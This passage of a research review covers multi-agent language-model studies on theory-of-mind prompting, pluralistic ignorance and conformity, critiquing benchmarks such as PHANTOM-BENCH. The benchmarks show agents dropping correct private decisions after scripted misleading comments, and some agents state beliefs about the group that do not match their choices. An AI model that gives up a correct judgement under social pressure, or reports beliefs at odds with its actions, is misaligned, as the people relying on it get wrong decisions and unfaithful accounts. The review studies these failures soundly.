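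Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) found a similar split between conduct and results in a much larger study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science*. They ran 41 open models through six economic games, usually with two groups of five players who knew the rules and payoffs. They scored play on a scale where 0 is the best joint outcome and 1 is the outcome when each player pursues only its own interest. Prompting the models to think about the other players moved scores 0.035 towards the best joint outcome. Prompting them to reason step by step had no detectable effect, so extra reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

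Better prediction may not be the cause either. In one of the games, ten players share a pool of 100 tokens, and each may take up to 10. The game triples whatever is left and divides it equally. Each token a player takes gains it 1 and costs it 0.3, whatever the others do. A player that predicted the others perfectly and cared only about its own payoff would therefore take all 10. If thinking about others leads an agent to take fewer, it has probably started to give weight to their interests. (The 0.035 is an average over all six games, so it is unclear how much of the effect arose in this one.)

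Kumar and colleagues then tested the same models on writing scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents took turns to analyse a dataset and write up the results. Each team could read earlier teams' files, and all four shared one budget. Over 17,388 runs, the prompt to think about others raised completeness, the share of required sections that the report included, by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It changed accuracy by 0.002 and quality by −0.001, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The interval for accuracy is −0.001 to 0.006, which rules out a sizeable average benefit.

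Kumar and colleagues suspect that the models could not apply their theory of mind while doing a demanding job. But a team that can open its predecessor's files has less need to guess what the predecessor was thinking.

### Wrong predictions and unnecessary ones

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) has the same ambiguity. Its three agents deliver food, medicine and security to a city of four districts, one of which is the depot. Each district uses up 10 units of each resource per turn and loses health when its stocks run low. Each agent acts seven times and relies on the others' messages for news of places it can't see. The researchers could switch on a private section where the agent wrote down what it expected the others to do, and another section for its beliefs about the game. A logic program checked those beliefs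 for contradictions.

Kostka and Chudziak tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. Beliefs about others had inconsistent effects. They write that less capable models often predicted their teammates wrongly and then coordinated badly. But they also report that Llama 3.1 8B did best with beliefs about others alone and that GPT-3.5-Turbo improved with both sections, and they conclude that weaker models gained most.

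The data don't show which account is right. Kostka and Chudziak present the median health scores and their 95% confidence intervals only as bars in a chart, without numerical values or significance tests, and they don't give the number of trials. The only overlap between intervals they describe in the text is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, rather than between the same model with and without beliefs about others. The study therefore doesn't establish that such beliefs helped or harmed any particular model.

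A prediction can fail to help because it is wrong or because the agent didn't need it. An experiment can distinguish these by giving the agent a correct prediction. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal et al., 2026) tested this in Overcooked, a shared-kitchen game, with agents built on the small model Qwen3-8B. Agents could see the kitchen but not each other's reasoning. Across three kitchens, with 30 runs in each, the plain agent averaged 94.7 points. Prompting it to consider what its partner saw, wanted and would do next raised the average to 96.4. An agent given its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7.

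Knowing the partner's plan thus added 23 points, while the instruction to work it out added fewer than 2. The agents' answers to direct questions suggest that the instruction helped so little because it made the agent think about its partner without making it much better informed. Given six options, the prompted agent correctly named its partner's next action 56.3% of the time, and the plain agent 55.3%. The prompted agent was slightly worse at saying what its partner thought the agent itself was trying to do.

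Sivakumaran and colleagues also included a control for extra reasoning, in which the agent drew up three plans and acted on the majority choice without special attention to its partner. They compared these controls with their method, ToM2Vec. During training, ToM2Vec has access to the partner's written reasoning. It records the model's internal state at ten points in that reasoning, each as a list of numbers, and trains the agent to produce ten similar lists from its own point of view. In play, the agent produces these lists before it reasons about its move.

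| Task | Plain agent | Majority of three plans | Prompt to consider others | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, average score | 94.7 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation, deals reached | 62% | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Decrypto, games won as decoder | 10.4% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Hanabi, score out of 25 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Collab Capture, success | 67% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Collab Escape, success | 75% | 75% | 75% | 92% |

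In Overcooked, taking the majority of three plans helped more than the prompt did. The prompt's 6-point advantage over the plain agent in negotiation could be due to chance over 100 games, and its striking result in Collab Capture, where two agents chase a third, comes from only six runs. ToM2Vec did at least as well as the prompt in every setting, and its agent answered more questions about its partner correctly. In Overcooked, it correctly predicted its partner's next action 64% of the time. The trained agent still raised the average Overcooked score from 167 to 185 when its partner was the much stronger GPT-5.4, so better models of a partner can help a team even when the partner is highly capable.

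### Why the results differ

Weak models are a likely cause when modelling teammates hurts a group. They predict badly, and acting on a bad prediction may be worse than ignoring a teammate. An agent that is only prompted to model its teammates also has no way to discard a bad guess, whereas the agent in *Hypothetical Minds* tested its guesses against what the other player did.

A model's general strength doesn't determine whether it benefits from modelling its teammates. In Riedl's game, the smallest model and one of the more successful ones had the largest losses. In the workplace scenarios, the belief record added 11 to 13 points to the checklist's score for GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Llama-4-Maverick, but only 1 or 2 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. A weaker model makes more mistakes about others but also has more room to improve.

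How well a model can model others depends on when it was released and whether it can reason before acting. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which a model must decide, among other things, whether it needs to ask a teammate what is in a container. Models released before GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without reasoning. The best models were nearly perfect when they could reason first.

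Reasoning about others can also overload an agent. In Riedl's experiments, Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles. An agent would settle on the midpoint of its range, consider that the others might be adjusting too, contemplate a higher number, then return to the instructions and start again. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once. He doesn't report whether the loops were more common in groups told to think about others, so the loops may not explain why that instruction went badly for Qwen3.

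Reducing reasoning doesn't always help, either. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), cutting back the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 reduced both their coordination and their basic progress in a team game. The problem in Riedl's game may be that more reasoning could not produce an answer, because an agent that doesn't know how many others there are and never sees their guesses has almost nothing on which to base a model of them.

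Teams might also fail because their members reason to the same depth and so make the same move, as Mu and colleagues found. None of the team experiments described here measured depth. Riedl gave every agent in a group the same instruction, which could have encouraged such clashes in a game where agents must differ. The explanation accounts for little in Overcooked, where Sivakumaran and colleagues tried Mu and colleagues' method of estimating a partner's depth. It scored 98.9, almost the same as the majority of three plans.

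In some tasks, agents may not need to predict each other. This fits the scientific reports and also the city simulation, where agents posted their plans in a shared record. It doesn't fit Overcooked, where correct predictions helped so much. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary how much agents can learn by reading or asking, but none of these experiments did so.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a 2026 frontier model with and without teammate modelling. The strongest model in the comparisons above is GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5.4 took part in the ToM2Vec experiments only as a partner, and the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro removed memory, communication or reasoning, but not teammate modelling. GPT-5's small gain over the privacy checklist could mean that strong models model their teammates without a prompt. It could equally mean that the prompts didn't improve GPT-5's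 predictions, just as they didn't improve Qwen3-8B's. To find out which, researchers would have to give a strong model its teammates' true intentions and measure how much its score rises.

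## When agents misjudge what the group privately thinks

Ruth and Karl ate noodles that neither of them wanted because each mistook the other's politeness for a preference. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) describes a similar mistake in Harvey's own family. On a hot afternoon in Coleman, Texas, his father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner, only because he thought the others might be bored. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey disagreed but thought he was the only one, so he said it sounded good and that he hoped his mother-in-law wanted to go. She said that of course she did. When they got home four hours later, hot, dusty and badly fed, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go.

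The family made the same mistake several times in a row. A person hears a remark that could express enthusiasm or mere politeness, and forms the false second-order belief that the speaker wants to go. The person then agrees to the trip against their own judgement, which gives the next person another remark to misread. By the time Harvey's mother-in-law answered, she had heard three people speak in favour of a trip that none of them wanted. In a larger group, this mistake can repeat often enough to become an information cascade.

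The family was in a state of pluralistic ignorance. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, credits the concept to the social psychologist Floyd Allport and defines it broadly as members of a group systematically misjudging their peers' attitudes and feelings. In the narrower sense of the term, this misjudgment leads most members to go along with a view they privately reject. To demonstrate the narrower sense, a researcher must show not only that people went along in public, but also what they privately thought, what they believed the others thought, and that this belief was why they went along.

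People may follow what they think is the group's view because they believe the group knows something, or because they don't want to be the odd one out. Psychologists call these informational and normative influence. Informational influence can be strong. Suppose three loan officers each judge an application alone. Approval and refusal are equally likely to be right, each officer is right 77% of the time, and their errors are independent. One officer thinks the bank should refuse. If she knew that both colleagues privately agreed, she could be 97% sure that refusal was right. If their vague remarks wrongly convince her that both privately want to approve, she should be only 23% sure, so it is sensible for her to switch to approval, and her only error is her belief about what her colleagues think.

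Harvey puts more weight on normative influence. He thinks people in organisations go along mainly because they fear that speaking up will cut them off from the others. In one of his cases, the president, the research vice-president and the research manager of a company each privately told a consultant that an expensive project would fail, but none had told the others. The vice-president thought he would probably lose his job if he questioned the project, and the manager admitted to writing ambiguous progress reports that his superiors could interpret as they liked. They voted unanimously to fund the project for another year, and the company later failed to meet a payroll. The manager's reports show how fear and misreading can reinforce each other, since people who hide their opinions send vague signals that others misread. Harvey picked his cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show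 how common the problem is.

### A drinking norm that students privately doubted

In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a study of how Princeton students felt about drinking on campus. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises its findings. Students from all four years rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniform other students' opinions were.

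In an earlier survey, Perkins and Berkowitz found a similar gap with a different question. Almost two thirds of students said the statement closest to their own view was a moderate one, that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than a fifth chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus.

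If students answer honestly and judge each other accurately, their average rating of themselves should match their average rating of the typical student. Some of the gap between the two ratings could come from students presenting themselves to researchers as more responsible than they are. But Prentice and Miller also found that male students' private attitudes shifted over time towards the position they wrongly thought the average student held. So a false belief about a group can become more accurate as members change their attitudes to match it.

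### Four agents and a set of scripted comments

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in language models. Its benchmark, PHANTOM-BENCH, contains 480 scenarios about financial compliance, content moderation, hiring, healthcare privacy and workplace safety. In each one, an agent decides whether to proceed, block, or send the case for further review. The facts support one of these answers. The researchers pick a plausible wrong answer, the "phantom target", and write comments that lean towards it.

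In one scenario, a bank officer reviews a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous digital wallets. The client has complete paperwork but gives a vague explanation. The right answer is further review, and the phantom target is to proceed. One comment is that unusual patterns are natural in the client's business, and another is that the client has supplied all the required documents. None of the comments states a decision.

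Four copies of the same model answer each scenario separately, under five conditions:

- **Private:** the agent sees only the case.
- **Observed public:** it also sees the vague comments, which the prompt attributes to the other agents. It gives its own decision and estimates what the others privately believe.
- **Informed transparency:** it sees the comments and the decisions that the other three agents made in private.
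- **Neutral public:** it sees comments that favour no answer, such as a remark about weighing the evidence.
- **Explicit vote:** the prompt states that a majority of the other agents support the phantom target.

The private–public gap is the agents' accuracy when deciding privately minus their accuracy after seeing the vague comments. The collective failure rate is the share of scenarios in which at least three of the four agents are right in private but at most one is right in public. Perceived belief error is the share of estimates that differ from the majority private decision of the other three agents, excluding cases where those three have no majority. The table gives the gap in percentage points and the other figures as percentages.

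| Model | Private accuracy | Public accuracy | Gap | Collective failure | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6 | 61.2 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 77.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.3 | 62.2 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 74.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7 | 66.0 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1 | 42.1 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 64.9 |
| Phi-4 | 76.0 | 59.3 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 70.5 |
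| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 63.7 | 47.0 | 16.7 | 31.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 59.8 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 29.2 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 55.6 |

Accuracy fell in every model. Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 77.0% to 29.2%, worse than guessing randomly among the three answers, and nearly half of its groups went from mostly right to mostly wrong. Only Gemini-3.5-Flash dates from 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

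With neutral comments, accuracy stayed within five points of its private level for eight of the nine models, so extra text alone would not have had the same effect on them. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell to 57.2% with neutral comments, slightly lower than with the vague ones. Its drop may have had nothing to do with what the comments implied about the group.

For six models, accuracy was lower with the vague comments than with the statement that a majority supported the wrong answer. This doesn't show that hints about a group are more powerful than votes, because the comments can contain arguments, while the statement about the majority gives no reasons. For example, a comment that the client's paperwork is complete is a reason to approve the transfer, and it could change an agent's mind even if the agent didn't consider what the others think. Sheshanarayana and colleagues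 acknowledge that their controls can't fully separate social influence from persuasion.

### Whether wrong beliefs caused the wrong decisions

The models' estimates of the group's private view were wrong in 56–77% of cases. An agent with no useful information could choose at random among the three answers and be wrong about 67% of the time. Four of the models did clearly worse than that, and two did about the same. The comments must have misled the four that did worse.

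The error rates are hard to interpret because the comments were meant to mislead the agents. The researchers wrote the comments in advance and gave every copy of the model the same ones. The agents whose private decisions counted as the right answer had not made any of these comments, but the prompt told each agent to estimate the others' beliefs "based only on their public comments". An agent that correctly noticed that the comments leaned towards approval would therefore often get the estimate wrong, as a careful human reader would.

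Without that instruction, an agent could have done better by ignoring the comments and assuming that the others judged the case as it would alone, since they were copies of the same model with the same facts.

The models' choices also often differed from their estimates of what the group privately favoured. Gemini-3.5-Flash estimated that the group favoured the phantom target in 65.8% of cases but chose that target in only 19.9%, so it went against its own estimate in at least 46% of cases. Qwen-2.5-7B chose the phantom target in 59.4% of cases but attributed it to the group in only 43.8%. In at least 16% of cases, it therefore chose the target while estimating that the group favoured another answer. A wrong belief about the group can't explain those choices, unless the model's stated estimate differed from whatever guided its decision.

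The model whose accuracy fell most had the lowest belief error, and the one with the highest belief error had a fairly small fall. But comparisons between models can't show what happens within a single decision, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their aggregate results don't show whether wrong beliefs caused the shifts. The direction of causation is also uncertain because the prompt asks for the decision before the estimate. A model that answers without reasoning first has already committed to a decision when it writes its estimate, so it may give an estimate that justifies that decision.

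Another check is which wrong answer agents chose when they abandoned a correct private answer. They had two to choose from, and only one was the phantom target. If the comments had only made them doubt their answers, about half should have chosen the target.

Qwen-2.5-7B abandoned a correct answer in 49.7% of all its decisions, and 85% of those moves were to the target answer, which is clear evidence of a pull toward it. For Qwen-2.5-32B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, only half of such moves were to the target. The same result would appear if the comments had made these two models favour one answer, such as further review, regardless of the case. Both models did fail collectively, but this is weak evidence that the agents were converging on an imagined group view.

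Sheshanarayana and colleagues give one example that fits the whole theory. All four copies of Qwen-2.5-32B privately chose to send a content-moderation case for review. After reading the comments, all four decided to let the content pass and said the group privately favoured doing so. The example shows that the pattern can occur, though the researchers selected it for that purpose.

The experiment also leaves out the last step of the trip to Abilene, because agents never saw each other's public decisions and so one agent's wrong choice could not mislead the next. The benchmark measures how four copies of a model each respond to the same misleading text. To test the full process, researchers would need agents to make their own private judgements and then write the comments themselves.

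### Twenty agents with assigned opinions

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) comes closer to this by letting the agents talk to each other. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discuss a norm or policy. The prompts assign 16 agents a private belief against it and 4 agents a belief in favour. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association is considering a ban on petrol-powered leaf blowers. The 16 opponents think that the two-year timetable is too fast, that costs will rise and that small landscaping firms will struggle.

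An opponent's prompt also explains why the agent would seem to be in the minority, for example because everyone who speaks up at meetings sounds enthusiastic. It gives the agent the goal of sharing its thoughts "while fitting in". Each agent states its view privately before the discussion, which has two rounds. Eight randomly chosen agents speak in each round, and every speaker sees all earlier messages.

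YS counts an opponent as conforming if its public statements are neutral or supportive, and he counts a scenario as pluralistic ignorance if more than half of the opponents conform. Average conformity ranged from 64% to 94% across eight models. To find out how much of this conformity came from the prompt, he tried removing the sentence about the apparent majority, replacing the goal of fitting in with a neutral one, and making both changes together. The table gives the percentage of opponents that conformed, to the nearest whole number.

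| Model | Full prompt | No apparent majority | No goal of fitting in | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 63 | 52 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79 | 97 | 90 | 89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 82 | 77 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 84 | 65 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 79 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 90 | 84 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 75 | 55 | 52 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94 | 92 | 94 | 92 |

Conformity was still 52–92% with neither element in the prompt, and YS concludes that it emerges from interaction between agents, not from instructions. But the prompt clearly contributed a good deal in some models, since Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell by 40 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro instead conformed more often when nothing in the prompt suggested it was outnumbered, which is the opposite of what a theory based on mistaken beliefs about the majority would predict.

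The reduced prompt still contains some pressure to conform. It describes who has endorsed the norm, and YS had instructed the model that wrote the scenarios to make these endorsements socially damaging to oppose. In the leaf-blower case, the description includes a warning that opponents could look as if they don't care about the environment. The prompt also labels the agent's opinion "your private belief", which a model could reasonably take as a hint to keep it private. But the strength of the endorsement made little difference. Average conformity stayed between 80% and 88% whether the norm was backed by a few casual supporters or by an order from those in charge.

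A more basic problem is that YS's study assigned the beliefs. The model plays a character who opposes a ban on leaf blowers, in a setting where such people tend to keep quiet, so it may conform simply because it is acting the part well. In PHANTOM-BENCH, by contrast, each private decision was the model's own answer to the case. The problem matters less for YS's main purpose, finding out whether groups of language models can simulate human societies, than for the question of whether agents at work will suppress conclusions they have reached themselves.

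The scoring is also questionable. YS rated each statement from −1 for strong opposition to +1 for strong support by looking for keywords such as "harmful" and "makes sense". A statement with no such words scored 0, which counted as conforming. An agent that asked whether small landscaping firms could have another year to switch would be raising the objection in its prompt, but the scorer might well miss it. Silence, caution and polite criticism can therefore all be counted as conforming.

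YS compared the scorer with human ratings on 100 scenarios played by GPT-4o-mini, and the two agreed 82% of the time. Conformity was 70% by the human ratings and 58% by the scorer, so the scorer seems not to have exaggerated conformity for that model. But GPT-4o-mini conformed least of the eight models, and models phrase things differently, so the scorer could err in either direction for the other seven. A simple further check, which YS does not report, would be to score the agents' private statements with the same keywords. If many of those also came out as neutral, the method would be missing opposition that the agents had expressed explicitly.

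The study tested for mistaken beliefs most directly by asking three of the models, after the discussion, what share of the group privately opposed the norm. The true share was always 80%.

| Model | Average estimate | Agents estimating below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 41.7% | 0.1% |

The figures for Kimi-K2.7 can't both be right. If only one agent in a thousand gave an estimate below 50%, the average could not be lower than 49.95%. A share of 99.9% would fit the average, so the reported share may be reversed, but the paper doesn't settle this. YS uses the average to argue that models with larger misperceptions conform more. The evidence for that link is weak because it comes from only three models, and the figures for one of them are in doubt.

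The GPT-4o-mini figures are consistent with each other but don't fit pluralistic ignorance well. About 85% of its agents thought at least half the group privately opposed the norm, yet 64% of those who opposed it themselves conformed. If both figures describe the same agents, at least about half of them conformed without believing they were outnumbered. They may have been following the instruction to fit in, or copying the tone of the discussion. GPT-4o fits better, because most of its agents thought opponents were in the minority. Conformity above 50% is therefore not enough to identify pluralistic ignorance, although YS's benchmark treats it as sufficient.

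### Telling a group what it privately thinks

If people stay silent because they misjudge what the group thinks, correcting that mistake should free them to act on their own judgement. Harvey recommends that one member call the others together, admit to having doubts and ask where everyone else stands. He writes that the problem can be almost absurdly easy to solve when the members really do agree.

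Schroeder and Prentice tested a more organised kind of disclosure on new students at Princeton. Some groups learned that students tend to overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking, and discussed why. The other groups discussed how to make responsible personal decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the first groups reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

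The result is borderline significant (*p* = 0.05) and relies on students' reports of their own drinking. The researchers questioned only 143 of the 452 participants again, because an article about the project in the student newspaper cut the follow-up short. Disclosure also does not always work on campuses. *A Close Look at Why One Social Norms Campaign Did Not Reduce Student Drinking* examines a case where it failed.

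In the Princeton experiment, disclosure did not seem to work by correcting students' estimates. By the follow-up, the gap between students' own comfort and the comfort they attributed to others had shrunk about equally in both sets of groups. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that learning about the misperception weakened the pressure to follow the norm without changing what students took the norm to be. A norm may lose much of its force once people know that not everyone supports it.

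In PHANTOM-BENCH, Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested disclosure on decisions that agents had got right in private but wrong after the vague comments. They showed those agents what the other three had decided in private. Eight of the models then corrected between 82% and 100% of these decisions. Llama-3.1-8B corrected only 62%, and its overall accuracy fell further, from 59.8% to 56.1%.

Something other than better beliefs about the group may have corrected the decisions. Most private decisions were correct, so showing an agent three of them often gave it the answer. An agent that only copied the majority would also have recovered. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered in 99.6% of cases, but it had also chosen the wrong answer 61% of the time when told that a majority supported that answer. A readiness to follow others may explain both results. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that the private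 decisions are useful evidence about the case itself.

Disclosure was much less reliable in YS's discussions. After two rounds, one speaker publicly dissented, using one of three messages, before two more rounds of discussion. YS counted the message as successful if the share of opponents speaking against the norm rose by more than 30 percentage points. The table gives the success rate over 100 scenarios for each of four models.

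| What the speaker says | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have concerns; am I the only one? | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several people have privately told me they share my concerns | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| I ran an anonymous poll, and 80% of us privately oppose this | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The speaker with concerns does roughly what Harvey recommends, but this rarely worked except with GPT-4o. For GPT-4o and Llama, the poll worked less well than a vague reference to several people, even though it gave the group the fact it was missing. YS takes this to mean that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. The scoring could also explain the result, because an agent that discusses the poll or proposes looking into its results may use no words that count as opposition.

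The two studies disclosed private views differently. In PHANTOM-BENCH, the prompt presented the private decisions as true, and agents had no reason to doubt them. In YS's study, the agents had only one speaker's word that a poll had taken place, and they had just read a discussion in which most people seemed to support the norm. A sceptical listener might reasonably have trusted the discussion more than the reported poll.

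The private views were also useful in different ways. A bank transfer either needs further review or it doesn't, so three independent judgements that it does are evidence for the right answer. An agent that learns from a poll that 80% of neighbours dislike a ban on leaf blowers finds out little about whether the ban is a good idea. The poll mainly makes it safer for the agent to say what it already thinks. That should help an agent whose goal is to fit in, but only if it believes the poll and expects the others to start speaking up too.

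Agents also had a simpler task in PHANTOM-BENCH, where they gave one label that no other agent would see. In YS's discussions, they had to speak against the norm in front of the group while playing characters whose prompts told them to fit in. The measures differ too. PHANTOM-BENCH counts individual decisions that return to the right answer, while YS's measure requires a large increase in open opposition across a whole group.

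The studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference explains their contrasting results. Researchers could separate some of the explanations by giving the same agents the same private views, once as a record in the prompt and once as a claim by another agent. They could also show agents false private decisions labelled as true. If agents follow these as readily as true ones, the recovery in PHANTOM-BENCH comes more from agents deferring to what they are told than from understanding the group better.

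## How errors about others spread through a group

In PHANTOM-BENCH, one agent's mistake could not affect another. In a real discussion, an agent that misjudges its colleagues may say something it only half believes, which the colleagues must then interpret. A small model shows how far such mistakes can shift a group's opinions. It adapts the opinion model of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people repeatedly average what they hear with their initial view, which they never entirely give up. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from real agents.

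### One misreading, repeated

Let opinions run from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour). Each agent has a private view *v*ᵢ that stays fixed. In public it states a blend, with weight 1 − λ on its own view and λ on its estimate of what the others privately think. An agent with λ = 0 speaks its mind, and one with λ = 1 only repeats what it takes to be the general opinion. If agent *i*'s estimate is off by *e*ᵢ, its public position is

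*x*ᵢ = (1 − λ)*v*ᵢ + λ(average private view of the others + *e*ᵢ).

The private views in both parts of the formula average to *v* over the whole group, so the mean public position is *v* plus λ times the average error. Suppose 100 agents have λ = 0.5 and each estimate is typically off by 0.3. If the errors are independent, high guesses largely cancel low ones. The average error is then typically 0.03 (0.3 divided by the square root of 100), which moves the mean public position by about 0.015. If all 100 agents err by 0.3 in the same direction, it moves by 0.15.

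Real errors are likely to be partly shared. When any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, and σ is the typical size of one error, the typical size of the average error among *n* agents is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.25, it is about 0.15 for 100 agents, and adding more agents barely reduces it.

In later rounds, the agents have each other's statements to go on. Suppose they take each public position for the speaker's private view, but with a constant bias *b*. A negative *b* could arise if agents put some of the enthusiasm they hear down to politeness. The mean public position after round *t* is then

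*m*ₜ = (1 − λ)*v* + λ(*m*ₜ₋₁ + *b*).

If the group starts at its private mean, the first round shifts it by λ*b*, the second by a further λ²*b*, the third by λ³*b*, and so on. These shifts add up to λ*b*/(1 − λ), so the group settles at

*v* + λ*b*/(1 − λ).

The table follows a group that is mildly in favour of a proposal, with *v* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.15.

| Round | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2/3 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
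| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Settles at | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

At λ = 0.5 the group stays in favour, though only half as strongly. At λ = 0.75 it turns against the proposal in the fourth round. The tipping point is λ = 2/3, where λ/(1 − λ) equals 2, the ratio of the private mean to the size of the bias.

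The agents never misread a single statement by more than 0.15, but their beliefs about each other end up much further from the truth. Once the group with λ = 0.75 settles, each agent hears an average of −0.15 and takes it to mean −0.30. The true private average is still 0.30, so the error has grown to 0.60.

Every agent in this group could speak against a proposal that all of them privately favour. If the private views range from 0.1 to 0.5, the public positions at λ = 0.75 end up between −0.20 and −0.10. They also span only a quarter of the range of the private views. This narrowing would happen even without bias, since every agent moves towards the same estimate, and it may be one reason the Princeton students overestimated how alike their peers' opinions were. An agent could avoid the mistake by allowing for its colleagues' own adjustments and working back from what they say to what they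 think.

Among other things, the model leaves out that private views can drift towards the supposed norm, as the male students' did, and that a bias may shrink as agents get to know each other.

### Cascades, which need no misjudgement

An information cascade can lead a group to the same kind of wrong agreement, even when everyone interprets everyone else correctly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992. Suppose agents choose one after another between two options, each equally likely to be the right one. Each agent has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. An agent follows its own clue when the evidence is balanced.

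The first agent follows its clue. If the second makes the same choice, its clue must have matched the first agent's. A third agent whose clue points the other way has two clues against one, so it can be 70% sure that the first two were right, and it joins them. It would have joined them whatever its clue was, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice and is in the same position as the third. The fourth and every later agent therefore follow too.

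The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts over. The group therefore ends up in a wrong cascade with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 21 agents each voted using only their own clue, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

In the cascade, evidence is lost because choices stop revealing clues, even though nobody has a false belief about anybody else. One could tell the two cases apart by asking the agents in private what they now believe. Agents in a cascade would stand by their public choices, since following was reasonable, while those in the biased group would disown theirs. A cascade is also fragile because everyone can work out that it rests on two clues. One new public clue pointing the other way is enough to make the next agents use their own clues again.

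### Following a majority when nothing is at stake

Experiments with language-model agents have mostly measured errors about the world, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem. Few measure what agents wrongly believe about each other. In a well-known study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia started each agent on one of two meaningless options at random. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each the current choices of all the others, and asked it to choose again. The study measures neither kind of error, because there was no right answer and the agents were shown everyone's position.

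Most of the models followed the majority, and one equation described nearly all of them. If *m* is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, the next agent picks the first option with probability

½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The researchers call β the majority force. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and a larger β makes it follow the majority more reliably. If 60% of a group holds the first option and β = 2, the next agent picks that option 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the agent picks it 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The majority tends to grow only when β is above 1. To reach complete agreement within a reasonable time, the group needs a larger β, about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

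For most models, β fell as the group grew, so above a certain size, which varied by model, a group was very unlikely to agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested. Broadly, models with higher scores on a general knowledge test could agree in larger groups.

In terms of the small model, these agents had no private view to set against the others' views, so we can learn little from the experiment about how much weight agents would put on others' views when they had evidence of their own. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, notes that the study did not test whether agents resist a majority that is wrong. In a press release, the news service AlphaGalileo nevertheless warns that groups of AI agents can agree completely on a wrong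 decision. That is possible, but the study can't show how often it happens. The AI models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Discussion that improves accuracy

Talking can help a group when there is a right answer. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 groups, normally of 32 agents running on one of four small models. Some groups answered maths problems with two possible answers, and each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. In the other groups, each agent played a person with a certain background, politics and personality, and agreed or disagreed with political statements. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages, each stating a position and one reason for it. The researchers labelled every link between two agents as friendly or unfriendly.

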